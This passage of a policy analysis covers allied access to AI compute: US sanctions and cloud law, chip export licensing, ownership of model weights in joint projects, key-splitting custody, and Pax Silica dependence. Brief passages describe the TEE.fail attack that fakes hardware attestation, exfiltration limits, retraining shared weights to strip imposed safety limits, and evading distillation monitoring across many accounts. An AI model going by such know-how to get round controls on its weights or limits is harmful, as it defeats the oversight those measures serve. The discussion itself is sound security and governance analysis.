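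Norway would have been better placed only if a Norwegian operator had held a working copy of the weights. Even then, the operator would have risked losing its supply of American chips if it ran the model in defiance of the US government.

Local chips would have been useful for running an open-weight backup only if the backup had already been installed and tested. A hospital that had to find chips, choose a model and connect it to patient records might have needed longer than the 18 days the order lasted.

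### What US law can require of a cloud company

A cloud company can also cut off everything a customer runs on its machines, no matter who made the model. Its contract normally lets it suspend an account for unpaid bills, security problems or legal reasons, and closing an account takes minutes. The US government can force it to cut off a customer through sanctions, mainly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Supreme Court's ruling against tariffs under that law did not remove the president's power to block dealings with foreign people and organizations.

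In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Although the court is in the Netherlands, a close US ally, Khan then lost access to his Microsoft email account, the Associated Press reported that May. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole.

Other governments' sanctions can also lead a provider to cut off access. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within about a week. A local court may be less help against a US order, because an American company that obeyed the court could face penalties at home.

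American authorities can also demand a customer's data. In 2013, US prosecutors sought emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and the company fought the warrant to the Supreme Court. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Prosecutors still need a warrant or another legal order. Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has also let intelligence agencies compel American providers to help them monitor foreigners abroad, without a warrant for each target.

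A provider can ask a judge to cancel a CLOUD Act demand if complying would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States, such as Britain or Australia. Customers can also encrypt stored files and keep the keys. This protects an archive better than an AI service, because chips normally have to work on decrypted data. Some newer chips can keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor, which makes it much harder for the operator to read.

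### What sovereign cloud contracts change

American companies have responded to these worries with "sovereign clouds", services that give customers in one country or region more control over where their data is stored and who runs the machines. Amazon opened one in Germany in January 2026, with local subsidiaries and staff who live in the EU. Amazon designed it to keep working if cut off from the rest of the company's network. But Amazon still owns it, so an American court could find that the parent company controls the data.

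In April 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court against any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. A lawsuit could delay a suspension, and a partner with the code could keep the service running, but neither helps much against a demand for data. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent.

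French customers can get stronger protection from a local operator that licenses American software. S3NS, for example, belongs to the French defense company Thales and runs Google's cloud technology. France's highest security label for cloud services, SecNumCloud, limits non-European shareholders to 24 percent individually and 39 percent collectively. Google does not hold the customers' data, so an order to Google would not easily reach that data. The American government could still make Google stop sending updates. S3NS could run the existing version for a while, but the software would gradually become less secure.

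Besides local storage, a government buying a sovereign cloud therefore needs an operator that can run the site alone, a legal right to the software, and a yearly test in which the operator disconnects the site from the American company for several days. It also needs models that will work during the test, because a local copy of a closed model that checks a license server in the United States would fail within hours.

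### Chip licenses and the Abu Dhabi campus

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides who may receive advanced chips. Its rules cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and resales between foreign companies, because the chips depend on American technology. BIS can act without warning or public consultation, and its July 2026 rule for the United Arab Emirates took effect the day it was released.

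Most close allies currently need no license. BIS stopped enforcing a worldwide requirement in May 2025 and repealed it in November 2026. But the November rule requires licenses for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because chips might be diverted from there, and the commerce secretary can add more countries. Thailand has been a US treaty ally since the 1950s, so an alliance does not guarantee license-free access. Companies with US headquarters are exempt in all five countries if the exporter files reports, so Microsoft can equip a site in Bangkok more easily than a Thai company can.

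For a partner it trusts only partly, such as the Emirates, Washington caps the number of chips it licenses and attaches conditions. In November 2025, the US government approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42, the Emirati company leading the Abu Dhabi campus, and Saudi Arabia's Humain. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, G42's allowance would use about 63 megawatts, less than a third of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. Filling the rest would require more approvals for G42, or chips that American companies brought in under their own approvals.

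In July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced case-by-case licenses for some recipients with a list. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the terms, which do not limit the number of chips.

| Recipient in the Emirates | Needs a license for advanced chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies and armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
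| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No, until April 6, 2027 | Must become US companies by then or apply again |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No | Covers subsidiaries; no end date |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Everyone else | Yes | Can ask to join the list; the commerce secretary decides within 30 days |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 could not pass its chips to an unlisted Emirati company. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Some Emirati companies have built compliance systems to meet earlier American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and smuggling, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Morgan Lewis expects those standards to guide what Washington asks of other companies in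 the region, and the rule to become the template for other partner countries.

The deadline for G42 and Core42 to "become US companies" gives the US government considerable power over the campus. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase. If the two companies moved their headquarters or ownership to the United States, the UAE would lose some control over machines on its own territory. Otherwise, G42 and Core42 would have to ask for permission again, while Microsoft and OpenAI would not.

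A partner's export terms can also improve for political reasons. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report, links the looser export rules to the Emirates' growing role in American strategy toward Iran. A later dispute could bring the restrictions back just as quickly.

An export ban would leave installed chips running, so its effect would build up slowly. At the current pace of improvement, a site that went two years without new chips would do about half as much work per watt as a competitor with the latest ones. Its owner could prepare by ordering early, but switching suppliers would not help much, because Nvidia's main rival, AMD, is also American.

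### Parts, repairs and updates

Clusters also need replacement parts. Meta recorded about 220 interruptions from faulty chips or chip memory during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips. At that rate, the cluster would lose about 9 percent of its chips in a year if every fault destroyed a different chip, but the real loss would be smaller because a restart fixes many faults. An operator with a good stock of spares could therefore keep most of a cluster working for several years, though a failed network switch or cooling pump could stop a whole section at once.

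Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no "kill switch" that would let it turn them off remotely, but it can stop supplying software updates. The installed software would keep running, but newly discovered security flaws would go unfixed and the newest AI models might not run well. The supply contract determines how long the manufacturer must provide parts and updates, but it usually excuses a supplier that stops because of a change in export law.

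US law can also restrict repairs. It bars anyone from servicing or using a controlled chip that they know was exported illegally. In guidance on chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allowed "bona fide" data-center operators to continue using and servicing their equipment "until further notice", a phrase that suggests the bureau believes it could withdraw this permission. The guidance does not define a bona fide operator (Holland & Knight, 2026).

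### The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. A new rule on remote access changed that on November 19. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

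The rule applies to data centers in every country, including allied ones. An operator needs a license to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Operators must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The requirement also applies if a customer signs up after the chips arrive. Data centers that were already serving such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt.

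Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s or a little over 300 Blackwell chips, about 3 percent of JUPITER. A customer with 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a frontier training run of 10^26 calculations, so the rule covers customers much smaller than frontier developers.

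American export licensing could affect ordinary European companies. Volvo Cars is Swedish, but its controlling owner, Geely, has its headquarters in Hangzhou, China. A German data center that rented Volvo 400 Blackwell chips to develop driving software would probably need an American license, even though the center, the customer and the work were all in Europe.

The threshold applies to "linked data centers" as a group, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A network of public computers that moved jobs automatically between countries might meet that definition, though EuroHPC's common login alone probably would not.

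BIS enforces the rule mainly through the supply of future chips. It can deny an operator licenses or blacklist it, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new license requirements. Control over this supply gives Washington influence over how foreign operators use the chips they already have. Operators can still object during the comment period, which ends on January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

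### Power, courts and lenders

The host country controls the electricity. A grid operator can disconnect a data center in minutes, and backup generators typically have fuel for a day or two. Governments can also take over companies in an emergency. In September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers ran short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

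A host country that seized an American data center would get the building and the chips, but it might not have the passwords, the operating software or the model weights. It could cut off the American company's access within minutes but might need months to use the site itself. The company could sue for compensation, which might take years.

Lenders can take control of a data center if its owner defaults on a loan. They often hold the chips and the tenant's rent as security. An owner that misses payments usually has a few weeks to catch up, after which the lenders can demand full repayment, replace the operator or sell the equipment. They have a reason to keep a paying tenant, but less reason to honor a promise of cheap computing time to the host government. The government can protect itself with a non-disturbance agreement, in which the lenders promise to respect its computing time if they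 take over. It should ask for this before the owner signs the loan.

The table shows who could stop each type of site and roughly how long users would have before they felt it.

| Layer | American hyperscaler's site in an allied country | Locally owned site with American chips | EuroHPC machine such as JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | US government; months to years, with license exemptions for American firms in some countries | US government; months to years, and the owner may need its own license | US government; months to years, with no license currently needed in Germany |
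| Parts and updates | Chip maker; months, but the company can move parts from other sites | Chip maker; months, depending on the owner's spares | Chip maker and system supplier; months, depending on the center's spares |
| Cloud operator | American company, by its own choice or under US orders; minutes to hours | Local company under local law; minutes to hours | German public computing center under its agreement with EuroHPC; minutes to hours |
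| Model provider | Developer of a closed model; hours | The same, but downloaded models keep running | The same, but downloaded models and users' own models keep running |
| Power and courts | Host government; minutes for power, days or longer for a court order | The same | The same, though Germany would be stopping a machine that EuroHPC owns |
| Lenders | The landlord's lenders if the company rents the site; weeks to months | The owner's lenders; weeks to months | None, because public budgets paid for the machine |

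## Who owns and holds the models trained on shared compute

A country that has its own chips and a copy of a model's weights can keep running the model after a foreign provider cuts off access. Helping to pay for the model does not guarantee a copy. EuroHPC, ITER, CERN and Intelsat have rules on research results or inventions, but nobody designed them for weights, and they would give members very different rights. A joint project would have to settle separately who owns the weights, who holds them, who may run the model and who may change it.

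### Four rights over a model

The owner of the weights has the legal right to decide who uses them. Holding the weights means having the file. Running the model means using it to get answers, on one's own chips or someone else's. The right to change or license the model covers retraining it for a new task and letting others use the result.

The rights to own, hold and run a model often belong to different parties. A hospital that downloads an open-weight model holds it and runs it, but the developer still owns it and may forbid some uses. A customer of a closed model can run it but does not hold or own it.

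A European competition shows how a state could pay for a model and get none of the four. In 2024 four start-ups won the Large AI Grand Challenge and shared €1 million and 8 million chip-hours on two EuroHPC supercomputers, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. The chip-hours equal about 900 chips running for a year. Each winner then had to either release its model for non-commercial use or publish its research findings, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database.

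If a winning start-up trained its model on Leonardo and chose to publish its findings, Italy, which helped pay for Leonardo, could read them but would not own the weights or have a copy. It could run or adapt the model only if the start-up agreed. If the start-up released the model instead, Italian researchers could download and run it, but Italian companies could not sell services based on it.

### What existing rules would mean for weights

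In its guidance for AI factories, EuroHPC JU tells most users to acknowledge the machine in publications, help publicize the work and submit a report. None of this transfers ownership, so a team that trains a model presumably keeps it. Most users must also share their results openly, but a scientific paper might be enough to satisfy that rule.

EuroHPC can set stricter terms for a particular competition. Cineca says the winner of EuroHPC's Frontier AI Grand Challenge must publish the model's weights and architecture. The winner, EUROPA, is a consortium under the Italian company Domyn that will build a model for all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). EuroLLM-22B is a smaller precedent. A European team trained it on EuroHPC machines, and anyone can use it for free, according to the University of Edinburgh.

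ITER's rules are more detailed. Its annex on intellectual property, which the US Department of Energy reproduces in a contract, separates what members bring to the project ("background") from what the project creates ("generated"). Whoever creates an invention owns it, and the ITER Organization owns what its staff create. Other members can use new inventions for free in publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, the owner has to offer other members terms at least as good as those it offers outsiders. For uses outside fusion, the annex only encourages the owner to agree terms with other members.

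The annex gives more protection to a company's existing trade secrets. ITER can use them for free to build, run and repair the reactor, but other members may have to pay. If the French company Mistral brought its training code to a joint laboratory on these terms, the laboratory could use the code, while Canada might have to buy a license. Members would need a record of who brought what. ITER keeps one in a database where its contractors declare their intellectual property (Takano, 2016, *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*).

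CERN's 1953 convention requires the organization to publish its results or make them generally available. CERN's main experiments release their data in stages, starting about five years after they collect it. A joint AI laboratory could also publish its weights after a delay, but five years would be far too long. With that delay, a model trained in December 2021, before ChatGPT's release, would not be published until December 2026.

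Under its 1971 operating agreement, Intelsat let contractors keep their inventions and acquired only the rights that it and its members needed. Members could request inventions and technical information from Intelsat's research contracts, use them for free in the satellite system, and negotiate fair terms with the owner for any other use. But according to Forethought, US arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programs. The US could also use export controls to block a transfer of model weights, even if a treaty promised it.

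| Rules | Who would own the weights | Would members get a copy? | Who could run the model | Who could change or license it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | The team that trained the model | Only if the team released it or the competition required it | The team and anyone it allowed | The team, unless it released the weights |
| ITER | The laboratory, or the member whose staff trained the model | Probably, though a license does not guarantee the file | Members, free for public research and at a price for business | Members at home; licenses for outsiders would need rules that all members accept |
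| CERN | The laboratory, with little control after release | Yes, like everyone else | Anyone | Anyone |
| Intelsat | The company that trained the model | On request, if weights count as technical information | Members, free within the joint project and at a price elsewhere | The company, and members within their license |

ITER's rules look like the best starting point because they give every member a lasting right and still let the project earn money. But they rely on a boundary around fusion research, and AI has no similar boundary because the same weights can serve a university and a software company. An AI treaty would also have to promise members a copy of the weights. Unlike patents, weights are not public, so a license to use them is worthless to a member that cannot get them.

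### Where to keep the weights

A model with 400 billion weights, the minimum size for the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. It fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second line in 11 minutes, and nobody can reliably get a copy back once it is out.

Open release gives every member a copy that no partner can withdraw. It also gives copies to rival states and criminals, and the laboratory loses most of its chance to charge for the model.

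The project could instead give each member a copy, which would protect members from one another but create more places to steal the weights from. Suppose each site has a 2 percent chance of having the weights stolen in any year, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 percent with one site and 60 percent with nine.

A single copy of a model, with guaranteed access for all members, is easier to guard than several. However, the host could cut the others off in a dispute despite the guarantee. A second site in another country would reduce that risk but add another place to protect.

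Under shared custody, the project encrypts the weights and divides the key so that no member can decrypt them alone. MacAskill's proposal for Forethought includes a version of this.

### A key that any five of nine members can rebuild

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key among several holders. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. Three members each receive one point on the line, at x = 1, 2 and 3, where the heights are 10, 13 and 16. Any two members can draw the line from their points and find the key, which is its height at x = 0, but one member alone cannot.

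To require five members, the project uses a curve with four random coefficients, a to d:

*f(x) = key + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴*

Member 1 receives f(1), member 2 receives f(2), and so on up to member 9. Five points determine this curve and therefore the key. Four points are compatible with every possible key. (Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a few shares reveal nothing.)

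In a joint project, it would work like this:

1. When training ends, a secure device creates a random key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The device calculates nine shares, sends one to each member, and erases the key and all unencrypted copies.
3. When members want to run the model, they check electronic evidence of what software the chosen machines are running. At least five then send their shares.
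4. The machines rebuild the key, decrypt the weights in their memory and begin answering users.
5. When the machines shut down, they lose the key and the decrypted weights. Restarting them takes five shares again.

Any five of the nine members could unlock the model, which makes 126 possible groups. Four members could lose their shares or refuse to help without stopping the other five, but if five refused, the model would stay locked. MacAskill would set the threshold at two-thirds of the nine founders, or six, so four could keep it locked. He adds the condition "if technically feasible", and his draft treaty text does not include the idea.

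Equal shares also conflict with his voting rules. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so its partners could not approve a release without it, yet any six of them could unlock the weights. The project could solve this by dividing the key into two halves, giving one to the United States and splitting the other so that any five of the other eight founders could rebuild it. Unlocking would then need the same support as a major decision. But the allies could never start the model without the United States, even if it had just cut them off from its own models.

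### Why control of the machines still matters

Chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, so dividing the key protects a model in storage much better than one that is running. Whoever controls the machines could try to copy the decrypted weights, or keep the model running after other members withdraw consent. Dividing the key offers even less protection during training, because the weights are in use for months before the project has a finished file to encrypt.

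Chips that keep data encrypted outside the processor help against a dishonest employee or a hacker, but they may not stop a government that controls the building. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from protected Intel and AMD server processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. They could then fake the evidence that a system with Nvidia chips was secure, the kind of evidence members would check in step 3. The attack requires physical access, which a host country can easily get.

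MacAskill wants the divided key to prevent the United States from taking over the project, but he would also put half of the computing power there. If the members had already unlocked a model for a site in Texas, their shares of the key would be little use against a seizure. For that case he relies on the founders' off switches, which would work only if nobody at the site had disabled them. Allies would be safer if the same model were already running on machines they controlled, because they could keep using it whatever happened in Texas.

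### Wide access or tight security

The usual protections against theft are to give very few people access to the weights, check their backgrounds, isolate the machines from the internet and have outsiders test the defenses. A project can also limit how fast data can leave the site. At 1 megabit per second, sending out an 800-gigabyte file would take 74 days, but the same connection could carry about 40 text answers a second, at 3 kilobytes each. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025.

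These measures also restrict legitimate users. Researchers who study how a model reaches its answers need the weights, and so do most companies that want to retrain it extensively. An army would want its own copy on a classified network, because the operators of a shared server might be able to read the questions it submits. Each exception adds people or machines that a spy could target.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose a European laboratory that would tighten access to its models as they became more dangerous. It would begin by publishing them. When that became too risky, it would license the weights to approved companies in return for funding. For models that posed extreme security risks, it would keep the weights and sell only the models' outputs. It would also divide its research into two security tiers and keep outside partners almost entirely out of the higher one.

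This is a sensible way to manage risk, but it would give members the weakest rights over the most capable models, which they would most want to keep in a dispute. Licensing also creates a security risk, because if ten companies hold the weights, a thief needs to break into only the least careful one.

### Members that leave

At ITER, licenses remain valid after a member withdraws. Intelsat also let departing members keep the rights they had acquired, and paid them for their share of the assets. MacAskill's draft treaty has no withdrawal clause.

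What a departing member keeps depends on where the weights are stored. A member with a copy could promise to delete it, but nobody could be sure that it had. A member with only guaranteed access could lose that access on the day it left, as Britain lost the secure Galileo service. If the departing member held a share of the key that decrypts the weights, the others could encrypt the weights again and issue new shares. The old share would then be useless unless four other members had also kept their old shares, along with a copy of the old encrypted file. Petropoulos and colleagues propose suspending or expelling a member that passes on technology without permission, but expulsion would not recover the technology.

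A fair rule would let a departing member keep a copy of every model finished while it was paying, but give it no right to later ones. This would make joining less risky, and the remaining members would lose little commercially because a model falls behind the frontier within months. Their main objection would be about security, since they could no longer check how well the former member guarded its copy.

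### Military use and later models

CERN's convention rules out military work, and ITER's members may use its technology only for peaceful purposes. An AI project could adopt the same rule, but could enforce it only on machines where it could monitor users. Forethought suggests that AI might do this monitoring. If a defense ministry had its own copy of the model, the other members would have to trust the ministry to follow the rule.

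MacAskill's draft would let members set limits on the AI's goals, for example to keep it from being loyal to one country or person. A member that held the weights could try to train those limits away for a tiny fraction of the model's cost. The draft also requires that nobody can realistically alter the models to make them unsafe. No one has shown a reliable way to stop a skilled user who has the weights from doing this, so the requirement is hard to reconcile with giving each member a working copy.

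Members would also need to agree on who owns models built from the shared one. ITER's annex treats work outside the project as the property of whoever did it. By that rule, a Canadian company that retrained the shared model at its own expense could probably keep the result. The project could require companies to share such models, but a hospital might then refuse to use its patient records for training, because a model can reveal some of its training data.

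A company with only a customer account can train a new model on the shared model's answers, without access to its weights. This method is called distillation. MacAskill's ban on outside training runs above 10^27 calculations would not prevent it, because a run the size of DeepSeek V3's takes about 3 × 10^24, roughly 300 times fewer. The project could forbid distillation in its terms of use and watch for customers who request unusually large numbers of answers, but a determined company could spread its requests over many accounts.

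## Whether pooling strengthens the alliance or deepens dependence on American firms

Most pooling so far has increased what allies could lose in a break with Washington more than what the United States could lose. Hosting American data centers slightly increases the potential American loss, while financing them mostly increases the ally's. Joint purchases still leave Europeans reliant on American chips, but give them months or years, rather than hours, to adjust to a cut-off. Allies control things that American AI companies need, above all memory chips and chipmaking machines, but using these as a threat would be expensive and would require several governments to stay united.

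### A test for dependence

A partner's dependence is the loss it would suffer if the other side cut the tie, given the time and cost of replacing it. The political scientist David Baldwin (1980) similarly measured dependence by the cost of breaking a relationship. As a formula:

*Loss = value lost per month × months until a replacement works + cost of the replacement*

Suppose an American model is worth $100 million a month to a national health service, beyond what it pays. If the supplier cut it off, and an equally good substitute took six months and $50 million to install, the health service would lose $650 million. If it already had an open-weight model installed that could do 80 percent of the job in the meantime, it would lose $170 million. The backup would save $480 million per cut-off, so at $20 million a year it would be worth having if the yearly chance of a cut-off were above about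 4 percent.

A country with no AI at all would score zero, so a high score alone is not a reason to refuse the service. The effect on an alliance depends on how the two sides' losses compare in size and timing. If both would lose heavily, both have a reason to settle disputes, but if only one would, the other can make demands. A government that is losing money today will usually give in before one that expects to lose money in two years.

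### How a hub becomes a weapon

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explained how lopsided relationships arise without anyone planning them. Businesses converge on a few central suppliers, or hubs, because these are efficient and already have most of the customers. It is then hard for any one business to leave. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). This gives it more power than a country that merely supplies another with wheat, because it can also affect trade between foreigners. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies, including some that may have had no American presence.

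The state also needs laws and agencies that can give orders to the hub. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies, when they agreed, could use the bank-messaging service SWIFT both to watch other countries and to cut them off. On the internet, the United States could watch other countries but had no legal means of making its companies expel them. For AI, it can now use export controls, which the Commerce Department applied to foreign users of Fable 5 in June 2026 and to Chinese customers of data centers worldwide in November.

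Chips fit this theory closely, since Nvidia and its main rival are both under American jurisdiction. AI models fit it less well, because open-weight models come from several countries. This makes part of the AI market look more like the oil market, which Farrell and Newman say has too many sellers for any state to control.

### The case for integration

Supporters of closer integration argue first that it is faster, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues do estimate that projects move fastest in the United States and the Emirates. But those estimates compare locations, and an American company building in Germany faces the same wait for a grid connection as a German one. At Loughton, Microsoft found that it could not speed up the British grid connection process. American companies do bring money, chip orders and customers, which the EU's gigafactories are still trying to find.

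The next premise, that allies gain capability now, is the strongest part of the case, because a hospital that waits years for a European model cannot recover the benefits it missed. But much of that gain comes from buying AI services, which a country can usually do without hosting or financing infrastructure. Pooling adds to the gain only if it creates capacity that would not otherwise exist. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it would, because no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and a coalition could combine its members' land, power, capital and supply chains.

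Supporters of pooling also argue that shared supply chains would discourage the United States from cutting off an ally, because it would hurt itself by doing so. American officials make a version of this argument for Pax Silica, their framework for AI supply chains.

### The dispute over Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The declaration calls for "reducing coercive dependencies", and members promise to "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners (full text in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*). Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, presented it in those terms when India joined in February, according to The Tribune's *As we sign Pax Silica Declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. In June he wrote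 that "shared supply chains builds shared economic security", as quoted in Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

The declaration could reduce what allies would lose if China stopped selling them minerals, but it has done less to protect them from American decisions. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity at a Pax Silica summit in Washington on June 25. The order against Fable 5 was still in force that day, with no exemption for founding members such as Britain and Japan. Helberg later said the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including that of allies, according to Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*. That may well have been the motive,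 but the order also kept the model from allied security teams that could have used it to find weaknesses in their own systems.

The EU signed the declaration on the day of the summit. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* reports that some member governments had feared Washington would use it to divide them. Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed separately. The Commission believed that a 2025 trade statement guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips, but it still planned to ask Washington to confirm that there would be no export restrictions. Under the same trade deal, the EU is set to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*.

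France called Pax Silica an attempt to colonize Europe, as The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* reports. Supporters replied that Europe cannot make enough advanced chips on its own and would do better to shape the rules from inside. The European Commission expects international cooperation to contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty" (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

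So far there is little sign of influence from inside. On November 15 the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco, partly to stop unauthorized transfers of AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The signatories, including Britain, Japan and the Emirates, proposed five working groups, one of them on technology security. Neither the EU nor any of its members signed, so the EU has no seat among the governments that proposed the groups, whether it declined to join or Washington left it out.

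Pax Silica has also produced little money. The State Department said in March that it intended to provide $250 million for a fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of it the government had spent. The biggest American technology companies spend $250 million on compute in a little over three hours. Host countries may also face political opposition. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields.

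Membership could even increase dependence if it became exclusive. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft American letter from August as telling partners that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Only Kazakhstan belonged to both the American and Chinese groups. The letter concerns membership in China's organization, and a hospital can download Chinese weights without its government joining anything. But if Washington also demanded that partners avoid Chinese models, the health service in the example would lose some of its best options for a cheap backup.

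### The case that dependence grows

Critics of integration can point first to how quickly a firm can withdraw a service, since Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the June order. Countries also cannot stockpile a service. Most members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, but a country cannot store a model's answers in advance because users have not yet asked the questions. It can store model weights and buy chips early, though chips lose value quickly.

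Profits and skills also tend to stay with the supplier. Most of a data center's capital cost is for computing equipment, and the host's workers learn to build and maintain the site, not to train the models that run there. Leicht adds that the gap may widen by itself, because a leading lab can use its best coding agents to build its next model while outsiders get weaker ones.

However, cutting off allies costs American companies revenue and gives customers a reason to leave. Farrell and Newman expected states to build alternatives to a hub if its owner used it as a weapon too often. They thought America's European allies were best able to do this, as Europe had already done in satellite navigation with Galileo. They also thought Europeans accepted American power over these networks because they gained more than they lost, which could still be true of AI after one 18-day interruption.

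Brookings takes a middle position, arguing that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can preserve some choice. The formula supports this, because even a weaker model that is ready to run sharply cuts an ally's losses.

### What allies could withhold

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield" for a joint laboratory without the United States. If Washington blocked chip sales to the laboratory, its members would withhold supplies that American AI companies need. The demand is modest because Washington would only have to let sales continue. The threat is aimed partly at Nvidia, which would lose business and could lobby the administration on the project's behalf. Leicht also assumes that Americans would not take the laboratory seriously enough to risk their own supply chain over it. He calls this a highly risky bet, and it would use up leverage that allies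 might prefer to save for gaining access to American models.

The table adds electricity and capital to the supplies he names. The times are rough judgments.

| What allies could withhold | Main holders | When American AI companies would feel it | Cost to the ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for AI chips | South Korea | Weeks to months, depending on stocks | Lost sales in its largest export industry |
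| New EUV machines, which print the finest chip patterns | Netherlands | A year or more | About €8 billion a year in sales, at the 2024 level |
| Service for installed EUV machines | Netherlands | Weeks to months | Damage to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea first |
| Chipmaking materials | Japan | Weeks to months | Customers look for other suppliers |
| Electricity for American data centers | Host countries | Minutes | Compensation claims, lost tax and fewer future investors |
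| New investment | Japan, South Korea, Gulf states | Months to years | Possible tariffs or loss of chip licenses |

Losing high-bandwidth memory would hurt American firms more than losing any other supply from allies, because AI chips need it and South Korean companies make most of it. The American company Micron could replace only part of that supply. If the shortage stopped Nvidia from shipping chips, the biggest American technology companies would have to postpone about $40 billion of equipment purchases a month, assuming that equipment is three-quarters of their compute spending. But the joint laboratory would be delayed too, because it would be waiting for the same chips.

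The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. Refusing to sell new ones would do little at first, because chipmakers could keep using the ones they have. Refusing to service them would work faster, but Nvidia's chips come from TSMC, so the Dutch government would have to hurt Taiwan to pressure Washington. The United States could retaliate directly, because ASML makes the light source for these machines in San Diego.

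Japan tried a milder version of this in 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. Korean chipmakers kept their factories running and developed other sources, while some Japanese suppliers lost business. This suggests that a threat of this kind may lose force once a state carries it out.

Governments might also stop cooperating because the costs and benefits fall on different countries. The Netherlands would lose ASML's sales, while every member of the laboratory would benefit from the chips. The other members could compensate the Netherlands by replacing the lost €8 billion a year, which would add less than a tenth to the laboratory's yearly budget. Compensating South Korea or Japan would be harder because they rely on American troops, and Leicht already doubts that either would join reliably.

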